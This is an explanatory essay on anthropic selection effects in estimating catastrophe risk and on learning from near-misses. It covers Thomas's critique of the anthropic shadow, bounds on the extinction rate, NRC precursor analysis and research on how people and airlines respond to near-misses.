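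Jonas Moss, commenting on Crisford's post, defended the view that survivors must take their survival as given and learn only from other evidence. Crisford replied with an example of two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player could learn nothing from surviving, keeping the same gun for a second round would be no safer than switching. But players who keep their gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1 percent for players who switch. Moss later withdrew the objection. The example is persuasive because the right choice is obvious to an outsider who is in no danger, and the player has no reason to choose differently.

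### The premise about who one is

Thomas's argument rests on a premise about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is. Some philosophers reject this premise. Normally, someone who knows that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads should be 50 percent confident in heads. But it is hard to decide at what point to apply this rule when the coin also affects how many people exist.

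Suppose that a coin landing heads leads to a world of 10 people and tails to a world of 100, and that Jacob exists in both. If Jacob knows who he is, he can give heads 50 percent. But he could also imagine knowing everything about the two worlds except which person he is, and give heads 50 percent then. Learning that he is Jacob should then raise his confidence in heads to 91 percent, because his chance of being Jacob was one in 10 in the small world and one in 100 in the large one. The rule therefore gives different answers depending on whether he applies it before or after learning who he is.

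Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who will ever live, so anyone who applies the rule in the stranger position will be more pessimistic about eruptions than the geological record alone would justify. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that people should expect the total number of humans not to be enormously larger than the number born so far. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses such reasoning to put the current risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 percent a year. According to the paper, however, the argument limits the number of future people, so humanity could still have a long future if the birth rate falls.

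One way to avoid the pessimistic result is to adopt the self-indication assumption, under which people should treat their own existence as evidence for worlds with more people in them. In Jacob's case this favours the larger world by ten to one and restores his confidence in heads to 50 percent. But the assumption also has strange results. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, examine a method that leads to similar conclusions. It would let a woman who had spent her whole life in a cell infer from her own existence, with 99.9 percent confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, an inference they regard as absurdly presumptuous.

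Thomas avoids the self-indication assumption by applying the rule only where people already know who they are, and he leaves aside what follows when they do not. He argues that it would be unfortunate if nobody could reason about a coin without first studying its eventual effects on the world's population. This is a good reason to prefer his premise, but not a proof of it. Rejecting the premise would not restore the anthropic shadow in its original form, because it would make Jill more pessimistic as well as Jack, even though her existence never depended on the volcanoes.

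### If there are many inhabited worlds

The cancellation is harder to defend if the universe contains many inhabited worlds. Thomas's example has a single Earth, whose survival depends on luck. With a billion Earths, a few would survive even very frequent and deadly eruptions, and the people on them would still find a quiet past. It would then be no surprise that someone had survived, whatever the eruption rate.

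Many scientists already reason like this about the origin of life. Brewer and colleagues consider a universe with N places suitable for life and conclude from an observer's existence that the chance of observers arising at any one place is probably not much below 1/N. If there are a million suitable places, one chance in 10,000 and one chance in 10 fit the evidence about equally well, because either would almost certainly produce observers somewhere. A defender of the shadow can ask why people should learn any more from life's survival than from its origin.

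In one of Thomas's comparisons, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he chose them for their age. If he had picked ten children at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be very good evidence. The question is whether people on Earth should think of their planet as a randomly chosen child or as a centenarian. When they refer to "this planet", they necessarily refer to one that has survived.

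Crisford found that the answer depends on the reference class, the group of observers of which people should imagine themselves a random member. To see how much this matters in the example of 11 periods and one eruption, suppose there are vast numbers of planets, all with the same steady population, and only eruptions can end life on them.

- If the reference class contains only people on planets that have survived exactly 11 periods so far, survival drops out. The evidence favours the higher eruption chance by about 4 to 1, and the anthropic shadow applies in full.
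- If it contains everyone who ever lives on any of the planets, people must also explain why they find themselves as late as the eleventh period. Few people live that late when eruptions are common. The evidence then favours the lower chance by about 8 to 1, less than the original 72 to 1 because of the doomsday argument.
- If people also accept the self-indication assumption, the 72 to 1 returns.

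Crisford considers the first choice arbitrary, and difficult even to define outside a simple model. It could mean everyone whose planet is 4.5 billion years old, or everyone whose species has had language for 100,000 years. Another reason to reject it comes from Brewer and colleagues, who argue that a reference class must be at least as large as the question. Someone who wants to know what share of worlds survive for 11 periods cannot find out by sampling only the worlds that did. But Brewer and colleagues accept a mild form of the doomsday argument, so their approach would probably preserve some of the pessimism.

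On planets where life is unlikely to last, most observers live early, so people who find that they are living late have learned something about the danger, even if they were certain that somebody would exist. They learn less about how likely life was to begin, because observers look much the same whether life begins easily or rarely.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, offers another defence of the anthropic shadow. He imagines that a natural nuclear reactor in the core of every Earth-like planet explodes and sterilises the surface, with a half-life of 100 million years. Earth would then have had about one chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years. If there were also universes where the half-life was 200 million years, they would contain about six million times as many surviving Earths, and people should expect to be in one of those. But Turchin argues that this can only reduce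 the danger people should expect to the lowest level that any Earth-like planet has, which is still high if all such planets are dangerous.

That is correct, but it assumes that people already know every such planet to be dangerous, like the dinner guests whose revolvers all had bullets in half the chambers. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a hypothetical reactor in the Earth's core. His related point about fragility is more worrying. A balloon may have survived for a long time and still be so close to bursting that a small push from outside destroys it. Turchin fears that the climate may be like this and that human emissions may be such a push. Even if Thomas is right about the shadow, a long period without disturbance is poor evidence about what a new disturbance would do.

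### Vacuum decay and the late formation of the Earth

The dispute affects estimates of real dangers, though sometimes surprisingly little. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) investigated how often nature destroys whole planets. Physicists had worried that a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a black hole, a clump of "strange" matter that converts ordinary matter, or a bubble of vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. People were often reassured that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years and Earth was still here. Tegmark and Bostrom thought this gave a false sense of security, because any observers on Earth would find that it had survived, even if such events typically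 sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years.

For most of these dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed anyone on Earth. The other planets have not collapsed into black holes, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay needed a different approach, because nobody could see it coming. If it were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before their region of space was likely to be destroyed. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when habitable planets form to calculate that the average time before such a catastrophe is more than 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence.

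Thomas reworks the calculation with all the evidence about timing, including the plain fact that this region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years. If τ is the average time before a catastrophe, the chance of lasting that long is:

e^(−13.7/τ)

This falls to 5 percent when τ is about 4.5 billion years, the same bound that a calculation that ignored selection effects would give. Thomas's bound implies a slightly safer universe than Tegmark and Bostrom's, but the two differ by less than a factor of two. Under either bound, natural vacuum decay is a negligible danger on any human timescale.

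The physicist Adrian Kent raised a separate objection in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that people can use the date of Earth's formation to estimate the rate of catastrophes only if those catastrophes also stop planets from forming. Asteroid impacts, for example, don't meet this condition, because an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which meets his condition.

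They also used the bound to reassure people about accelerators. If natural catastrophes happen at most once per billion years, and natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in the accelerator, the added risk would be at most one in a trillion a year. Kent pointed out that natural collisions were only 10 times as frequent under the most cautious assumptions in the original safety report. This would make the bound on the added risk a hundred times weaker, a much larger correction than any in the dispute about the anthropic shadow.

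*Probing the Improbable* (2008) calls the original report flawed because it ignored selection effects, and notes that the accelerator had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom accounted for them. If Thomas is right, omitting them was not a mistake. But nobody had made that argument when the accelerator started, so the people who relied on the report were lucky that the omission turned out not to matter.

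### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity's own record is a better source of evidence about natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from fossils which show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant extinction rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is:

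e^(−μt)

If the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, surviving for 200,000 years would be only a millionth as likely as if the risk were close to zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a higher natural risk almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, survival would be a tenth as likely, so that bound is tighter but less certain. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the tighter bound becomes 1 in 870,000. The method covers natural dangers nobody has thought of, since those would also have cut survival short.

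Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether the anthropic shadow could have misled them. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case anyone able to date fossils would necessarily find a long human past. They model this delay in four ways: as a single lucky step, a step that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, and a fixed waiting period.

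With a single lucky step, the bounds never weaken by more than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is, because survivors in a very dangerous world would have taken the step early. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years and typically needed a million years to become scientists, the few who succeeded would have done so in about 1,000 years, rather than after 200,000 years of history. The second and third models give similar results unless their settings make it almost impossible for scientists to appear early.

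If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, all scientists will find at least that much history, and on this approach they can learn nothing about the danger from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed waiting period implausible. The timing of human development evidently could vary a great deal, since people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar changes became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

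Thomas argues that they did not need this defence. Their adjusted calculation takes it as given that humans lived long enough to become observers, and then asks what further survival adds. But living that long is also evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, the formula becomes the original e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that humans would have become observers by now, given that they survived. The second factor does not depend on μ, so all the original bounds hold, even with a fixed waiting period. The two sides therefore agree almost entirely about three of the four models, but disagree completely about the most extreme one.

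Evidence from other species makes the low bounds more credible, because humans could have existed whether or not those species lasted. *Homo erectus* survived for about 1.7 million years. High estimates of the mammal extinction rate are about 1.8 per million species-years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. These figures all correspond to annual rates well below 1 in 14,000.

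Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are an apparent exception, since one recent estimate is that they happen about every 17,000 years. But they seem to be much less deadly than the catastrophe in the example from Ćirković and colleagues, where Q = 0.1. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time. If Toba had nearly killed everyone, other species should have suffered more.

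### What the long record leaves out

These bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined since early humans faced them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that 200,000 years of survival cannot rule out a much higher risk from nuclear weapons or man-made climate change. The bounds still limit what can be claimed about dangers that are partly natural and partly man-made. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year must also believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made this danger between 14 and 870 times worse than its natural level.

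The record for nuclear war is only 81 years long, and the anthropic shadow is one of the smaller problems in interpreting it. Most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors to record them. If an observer had an even chance of surviving one, the correction that Ćirković and colleagues propose would at most double the estimated risk. The choice between Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior makes as much difference, and it matters only because the record is so short. Waiting for a longer record would mean running the risk for centuries, so researchers have looked for more information in past years, including the near-misses.

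## Estimating the chance of disaster from near-misses

If two airliners miss each other by fifty feet, a list of air disasters will not record it. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations can learn from rare events they have seen once or never. They treated what happened as a single draw from the many histories that could have happened. If the evening of the near-miss could be replayed a hundred times with small differences in timing, the two airliners might collide in thirty of the replays. The near-miss is therefore evidence about the chance of a collision, even though none occurred. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends the same view to people who work in aviation safety.

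March and colleagues also noticed that an avoided collision is evidence that the danger is real, because two aircraft were on a collision course, but also that the protection works, because a pilot saw the other aircraft and turned away. Anyone estimating the chance of a collision has to take both into account.

The U.S. Bureau of Transportation Statistics separates some of these cases when it classifies near-collisions between aircraft. It classes a near-collision as critical if the aircraft missed each other by chance, usually with less than 100 feet between them. Another class covers encounters that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted. Both kinds of encounter end without damage, but protection worked only in the second.

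A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps in a known path to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes it as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse situation. An emergency pump that fails a routine test is a precursor even if nobody needed the pump that day.

### Multiplying the steps

To get a probability from near-misses, analysts break the path to disaster into steps. The path starts with an initiating event, such as two aircraft on a collision course or a power cut at a nuclear plant. One or more barriers then stand between that event and the disaster. With a single barrier, the yearly risk is roughly:

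λ × q

Here λ is the number of initiating events expected in a year, and q is the chance that the barrier fails when one occurs. With several barriers, q is the product of each barrier's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed.

Suppose an analyst's opinion about λ, the yearly rate of initiating events, carries as much weight as seeing one such event in ten years. A Gamma distribution with a mean of 0.1 a year represents this opinion. The analyst's opinion about q, the chance that the barrier fails, carries as much weight as seeing it fail once in ten trials, which is a Beta(1, 9) distribution with a mean of 0.1. The starting risk of disaster is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent a year.

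With these distributions, the analyst can simply add real data to the imaginary data. Suppose that ten more years pass without a disaster and that the barrier stops k initiating events in that time, each of which is a near-miss. The analyst has now seen 1 + k initiating events in 20 years, and one barrier failure in 10 + k trials. The new estimate of the yearly risk is:

(1 + k)/20 × 1/(10 + k)

| Near-misses in ten years | Initiating events a year | Chance that the barrier fails | Yearly risk |
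|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.91% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 8.3% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 7.7% | 1.54% |

Someone who knew only that there had been no disaster would lower the estimate from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent in all four cases. Someone who also knew about the near-misses should halve the estimate after one decade and raise it by half after another.

Near-misses can raise or lower the estimated risk of disaster because each one raises the estimated rate of initiating events but lowers the estimated chance that the barrier fails. If one near-miss occurs in ten years, as the analyst expected, the estimated rate ends where it started, and the barrier's success lowers the risk slightly. Three near-misses in the same period double the estimated rate, which outweighs the barrier's three successes, so the risk rises.

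The result also depends on whether the analyst was less certain beforehand about the rate or about the barrier. If the analyst's opinion about the rate had been worth 100 imaginary events in 1,000 years, ten years without a near-miss would leave the estimated risk at 0.99 percent, and ten years with three would lower it to 0.78 percent. The estimate would fall because three events would hardly change the rate, while the barrier would have passed three tests. In this model, an extra near-miss raises the estimate only if the opinion about the rate is worth fewer imaginary events than the opinion about the barrier is worth imaginary trials. Near-misses should therefore worry people most when they had little idea how often the danger arose.

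A run of near-misses does not mean that an accident is "overdue". *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American workplace health association, calls that belief a version of the gambler's fallacy. In its example, the danger stays the same and only the analyst's estimate of it changes.

The example also assumes that the barrier prevented a collision in every near-miss. If the pilots in one of the three cases never saw each other and missed by luck, the barrier failed that time. The estimated chance of barrier failure is then 2 in 13 instead of 1 in 13, and the analyst also needs to include the chance that a barrier failure leads to a collision.

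Real cases are less tidy, and statisticians have proposed various formulas for them. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) compared several of these by simulation. In a simulation the true accident rate is known, which it never is for a real industry with few accidents.

### Precursors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme of this kind in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and has run it ever since. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the programme to a review committee's 1978 recommendation to analyse possible precursors as they occurred.

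US law requires nuclear plants to report certain failures and unusual events. For each serious report, analysts use a model of the plant that lists the paths from initiating events to a damaged reactor core. They mark everything that failed in the real event as failed, then calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and a last means of cooling with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1 in 25,000. If one generator failed during the event, the chance is 1 in 500.

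When inspectors find equipment that would not have worked if needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. It is an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000.

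One of the highest results on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list is for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer started it while using a candle to look for air leaks, and it damaged the control cables of two reactors. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators had to cool it partly with pumps meant for other purposes. According to the model, the probability of core damage from that point was 0.4.

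The latest significant precursor on the list, which runs to July 2024, is from Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated, which made a serious loss of cooling water more likely. After such a loss, pumps would have had to recirculate water from a sump, but debris might have clogged the sump's screens, and the pumps might have failed. The commission put the combined risk at 0.006, or about 1 in 170. A count of dramatic incidents would not have included this precursor, because no accident was under way.

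Davis-Besse also had a more famous precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The commission had no precursor programme in 1977, but it now rates that year's event at 1 in 1,000.

According to Sattison, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. A hundred reactors would have one about every four years at that rate. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 precursors, and the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one about every sixty years for a hundred reactors. Precursors had increased from about 15 a year to 29, but they were less serious. Sattison attributes this to more reliable systems, added protection and weaker links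 between one failure and the next.

The later record allows a rough check. From 1980 to 2024, American plants ran for about 4,500 reactor-years without another such accident. At the first rate, they should have had about ten, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 30,000. At the second rate, the chance of none is about 50%. The first rate clearly did not continue, but we can't tell from this whether the plants became safer or the first estimate was too high.

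The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 165 event reports for 2024. Analysts studied 24 of them as possible precursors and identified nine. Another came from an inspection, bringing the total to ten, though some of these results were provisional. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history.

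That fall in numbers is less reassuring than it looks, because two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and concluded that safety efforts by plants and regulators remained effective. But with so few serious events, a statistical test could easily miss a real increase. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record for a three-year period, yet the trend was not statistically significant.

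### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two barriers gives the chance that both fail only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100 times. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail once in 10,000 times. But if one in ten of the first barrier's failures has a cause that also disables the second, both will fail at least once in 1,000 times. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would not prevent the failures that come from this shared cause.

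In several nuclear precursors, the same problem affected all the redundant equipment at once. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, two breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically both failed because the same latch mechanism jammed in each. This happened twice, three days apart, and operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, beads of resin leaked from water-treatment equipment into a storage tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps, so having three pumps was little better than having one.

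Shared causes can also make past successes misleading. A cooling system may work in ten ordinary shutdowns and fail in the eleventh because whatever caused the shutdown also disabled the cooling. The Browns Ferry fire did this by burning cables that several systems depended on. Successes in ordinary shutdowns are evidence about a different kind of event. Precursors are still one of the main ways to discover such links, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses them to correct how its models treat shared causes.

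Unrelated faults can also overlap without anyone noticing at the time. The commission describes a diesel generator that fails its monthly test and turns out to have been useless since the previous test. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five days that month, the plant had no working generator for those five days. Analysts search other event reports for these overlaps, but only up to a year back. Plants also do not usually have to report the failure of one of several parallel parts in a system.

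### Events nobody reports and paths nobody has drawn

In the worked example, an analyst who hears of only one of three near-misses will estimate the risk at 0.91 percent instead of 1.54 percent, and will think the danger has fallen when the estimate should have risen. Conversely, if people start reporting a larger share of near-misses, the danger appears to grow.

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how incentives affect the reporting of near-misses in aviation. A pilot who reports a near-collision to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may face action for breaking a rule. A separate system run by NASA removes names and gives pilots limited immunity, so it collects more candid reports. But the number of reports changes with the incentives to file them, so a rise or fall does not reliably show a change in safety. Automatic monitoring of aircraft gives more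 dependable counts but less information about why things went wrong.

Official definitions can also remove events from the record. Tamuz describes a near-miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers did not report because it did not technically count as an operational error. The nuclear programme has a milder version of this problem. In 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana led to an automatic shutdown with a 6 in a million chance of core damage. This was above the usual threshold for a precursor, but the commission sets a higher one for shutdowns at some plants. Waterford's was 18 in a million, so the fire does not appear among the year's precursors. There are good reasons to leave out fairly routine shutdowns, but the count then depends partly on where the commission sets these thresholds.

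Nuclear plants probably have one of the better reporting systems. Inspectors work permanently at each site and the penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, alongside 28 precursors, the report for 1990 identified 53 events that might have been significant but were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information.

An analyst also cannot recognise a precursor on a path that is missing from the model. The first nuclear models covered only four initiating events, so analysts had to build special models for some of the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020. As of 2024, almost fifty years after the Browns Ferry fire, most of the models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts make a rougher judgement about those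 risks.

Near-misses can reveal an overlooked path to an accident if someone reads the reports closely. *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs* (Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues, 2013) lists the discovery of such paths among the benefits of studying precursors. Analysts at the NASA system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. Everyone had relied on that distance for protection, but the reports showed that it was too short. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the right people at the FAA, and nobody corrected the problem until after several accidents. The analysts needed no calculation to see the danger, and counting near-misses alone would probably not have revealed it.

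### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

Most organisations have many minor accidents but few near-misses that could have led to disaster. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The book became famous for this ratio. Tamuz notes that engineers have long shared Heinrich's assumption that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. If that is true, a company could estimate its most serious dangers from its minor accidents, and reduce them by preventing minor accidents of every kind.

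Heinrich's claim was narrower than some later versions of it. *Deciding When to Investigate a Precursor Incident*, by TapRooT, a company that sells accident investigation methods, quotes his explanation that the 300 were falls and other accidents with "narrow escapes from injury", not simply unsafe practices. Later writers redrew his pyramid without this restriction, which made it easier to treat any careless act as a step towards a death.

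The ratio also varies. Cermelli, Pettinato and colleagues (2019), in *Major Accident Prevention*, cite a 1997 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that gave 1:7:189. The same report found that some near-misses involve no hazard that could cause a fatal or major accident. This is a more serious objection than the variation, because even an accurate ratio could then be useless for prevention.

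Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and falls and three gas leaks in a year, and only the leaks could cause an explosion. If better flooring halves the slips and falls, total incidents drop from 303 to 153, but an explosion is as likely as before. Managers who judged the danger by the total would think they had almost halved it. They would do better to look at incidents that could have led to the disaster they fear, such as gas leaks that did not ignite. Preventing slips and falls is still worthwhile because they injure people.

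### The last barrier

For a terminal failure, near-misses provide very little evidence about the last barrier, because nobody can study a case in which it failed. If Thomas is right about survival, the barrier's past successes count as ordinary evidence, but there are usually too few of them to prove much. In the worked example, the estimate of 7.7 percent after three near-misses comes mostly from the analyst's original opinion. By the same 95 percent standard used for a clean record, three successes alone are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. Showing that the barrier fails less than once in 100 times would take about 300 near-misses without a disaster.

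Two analysts can therefore see the same near-misses and agree on how often the danger arises, yet still disagree widely about how likely it is to end in disaster. If one starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in 10 trials, and the other with one equivalent to one failure in 100, then after three near-misses they will estimate the yearly risk at 1.54 and 0.19 percent, respectively.

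Engineers can often solve this problem by testing each barrier separately. If a hundred plants each have two diesel generators and start every generator once a month, they get 2,400 trials a year without cutting the power to a reactor. The greatest advantage of breaking the path into steps is that a disaster nobody could survive may consist of failures that people can survive and study one at a time. Engineers also need to check whether those failures could happen together.

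Analysts cannot test some barriers to human extinction this way. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether the survivors of a global war could grow enough food, or whether a pandemic that escaped all control would die out before it reached everyone. Analysts have to use theory or smaller cases to estimate the chance that such a barrier would fail. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, so could the final one, however many near-misses inform the rest of the calculation.

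## How people and organisations respond to near-misses

Few people calculate the risk after a near-miss; they mainly notice that nothing bad happened. AIHA points out that most people have never had a serious accident, so their own experience suggests that precautions are unnecessary and that near-misses are false alarms. A near-miss can therefore make people more willing to take a risk, when it should make them examine the danger more closely.

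### A simulated space mission

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested whether people treat near-misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, but quite differently after a failure.

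If an organisation promotes people on ratings like these, a manager who takes a bad gamble and wins has no reason to change. Dillon and Tinsley call this a lost chance to learn for both the manager and the organisation.

Dillon and Tinsley then had students run a simulated mission with a rover, a wheeled vehicle that explores the surface of a planet. All the students saw data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. The students ran the rover day by day and could look up estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. They were offered payoffs so that they had something to lose. Those who had the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier course.

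These participants may have been reasoning well, since a near-miss can justify a lower estimate of danger. Dillon and Tinsley considered this possibility and distinguished statistical risk, the probability of failure that a person would calculate, from perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation feels. Their analysis suggested that near-misses lowered perceived risk without necessarily lowering the probability people assigned to failure.

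Two people might agree that a storm has a 10 percent chance of wrecking the rover. One, who has heard that the rover survived an earlier storm, feels fairly safe and drives on, while the other stops. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people's feeling of risk comes from association and their probability estimate from following rules, which would explain how the two can differ. If they are right, telling people the correct odds may not change their behaviour much, because they may already know the odds.

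Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, offers a somewhat different account based on four studies. He treats the riskier choices people make after near-misses as base-rate neglect, in which they give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. He argues that people do this more when they think about a situation concretely. That may be a problem for the engineers and operators closest to a hazard, whose work requires them to think concretely about it.

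### "It held" and "it almost happened"

Near-misses can reassure people or make them more cautious. Suppose a hurricane passes over two equally exposed houses and leaves both standing. One is undamaged. At the other, a tree crushes an empty car in which the owner had been sitting an hour earlier. The first owner may conclude that the house can withstand a hurricane, while the second may leave early next time.

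*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near-misses, which people read as disasters that did not occur, from "vulnerable" ones, which people read as disasters that almost happened. In the study's decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil rigs in the path of a storm, resilient near-misses led people to underestimate the next danger and take more risk. Vulnerable near-misses can make people more careful.

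Tinsley and colleagues count good outcomes as near-misses only if they depended on chance. They exclude disasters averted by a heroic last-minute effort, so they would not count two airliners that miss each other because a pilot turned away. Their results are about how people respond to luck, and do not show that people always learn the wrong thing when protection works.

Expertise does not seem to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near-miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied responses to floods and hurricanes, and according to Newswise, a press-release service, both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after a near-miss. But personality seems to matter. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a study in which 298 people answered a questionnaire about how they tend to interpret near-misses.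 Their answers helped to predict how each of them would respond to a near-disaster in a written scenario.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In field data from 1978, people who had escaped flood damage by luck tended to let their flood insurance lapse, which fits the experiments. However, a field study of Hurricanes Bertha and Fran found only a minor effect, according to a summary of the hurricane research on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk.

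*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, suggests the opposite. About a quarter of the students (106) had had a close call in the past year, and between 78 and 91 percent of them reported higher levels of perceived risk, depending on the hazard. Of the 58 who had suffered a severe injury, 98 percent reported higher levels for every hazard. The survey cannot show that close calls caused the concern, because worried students may also be quicker to notice and remember close calls. The result is still compatible with the distinction that Tinsley and colleagues draw, because students probably recognise a close call with a bull or a tractor as a disaster that almost happened.

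### Airlines and rockets

Airlines have so few accidents that they have had to depend on near-misses more than most industries. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines' safety improved after different kinds of event. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the possible danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that carried no clear warning.

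In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Peter Madsen, who led the study, gives two conditions for learning from a near-miss. The near-miss must fall into a recognised category, and people must know that events in that category have caused accidents before. The Enterprise, a business newspaper, reports that airlines tended to overlook events such as faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, congestion on taxiways and the sudden incapacity of a crew member.

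Madsen's second condition is a serious problem for avoiding terminal failures. Even in an industry that watches its near-misses unusually closely, people seem to take a near-miss seriously because something like it has already killed someone. A failure that leaves no survivors cannot provide that example, so people would need another reason to recognise the danger, such as a calculation or a smaller accident of the same type.

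Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Their 2010 paper, summarised in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure and 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, they would retain about 70 percent and 4 percent after three years. The paper also found that organisations learned little from near-misses and small failures.

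These figures may overstate how much organisations learn from failing. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticises the standard method, which predicts whether an attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. To test the method, the researchers generated 1,000 random outcomes with a constant 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning was possible. The method still gave a statistically significant estimate that each past failure lowered the chance of another by about 3 percentage points. When they repeated the test on 1,000 random datasets, most of the results were wrongly significant.

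The error comes from the way the counts build up. After each failure, an organisation has a run of successful launches that ends with the next failure, so that failure always comes when the count of successes in that run is highest. The method therefore makes successes appear to raise the risk of failure, and each failure then has to appear to lower it again.

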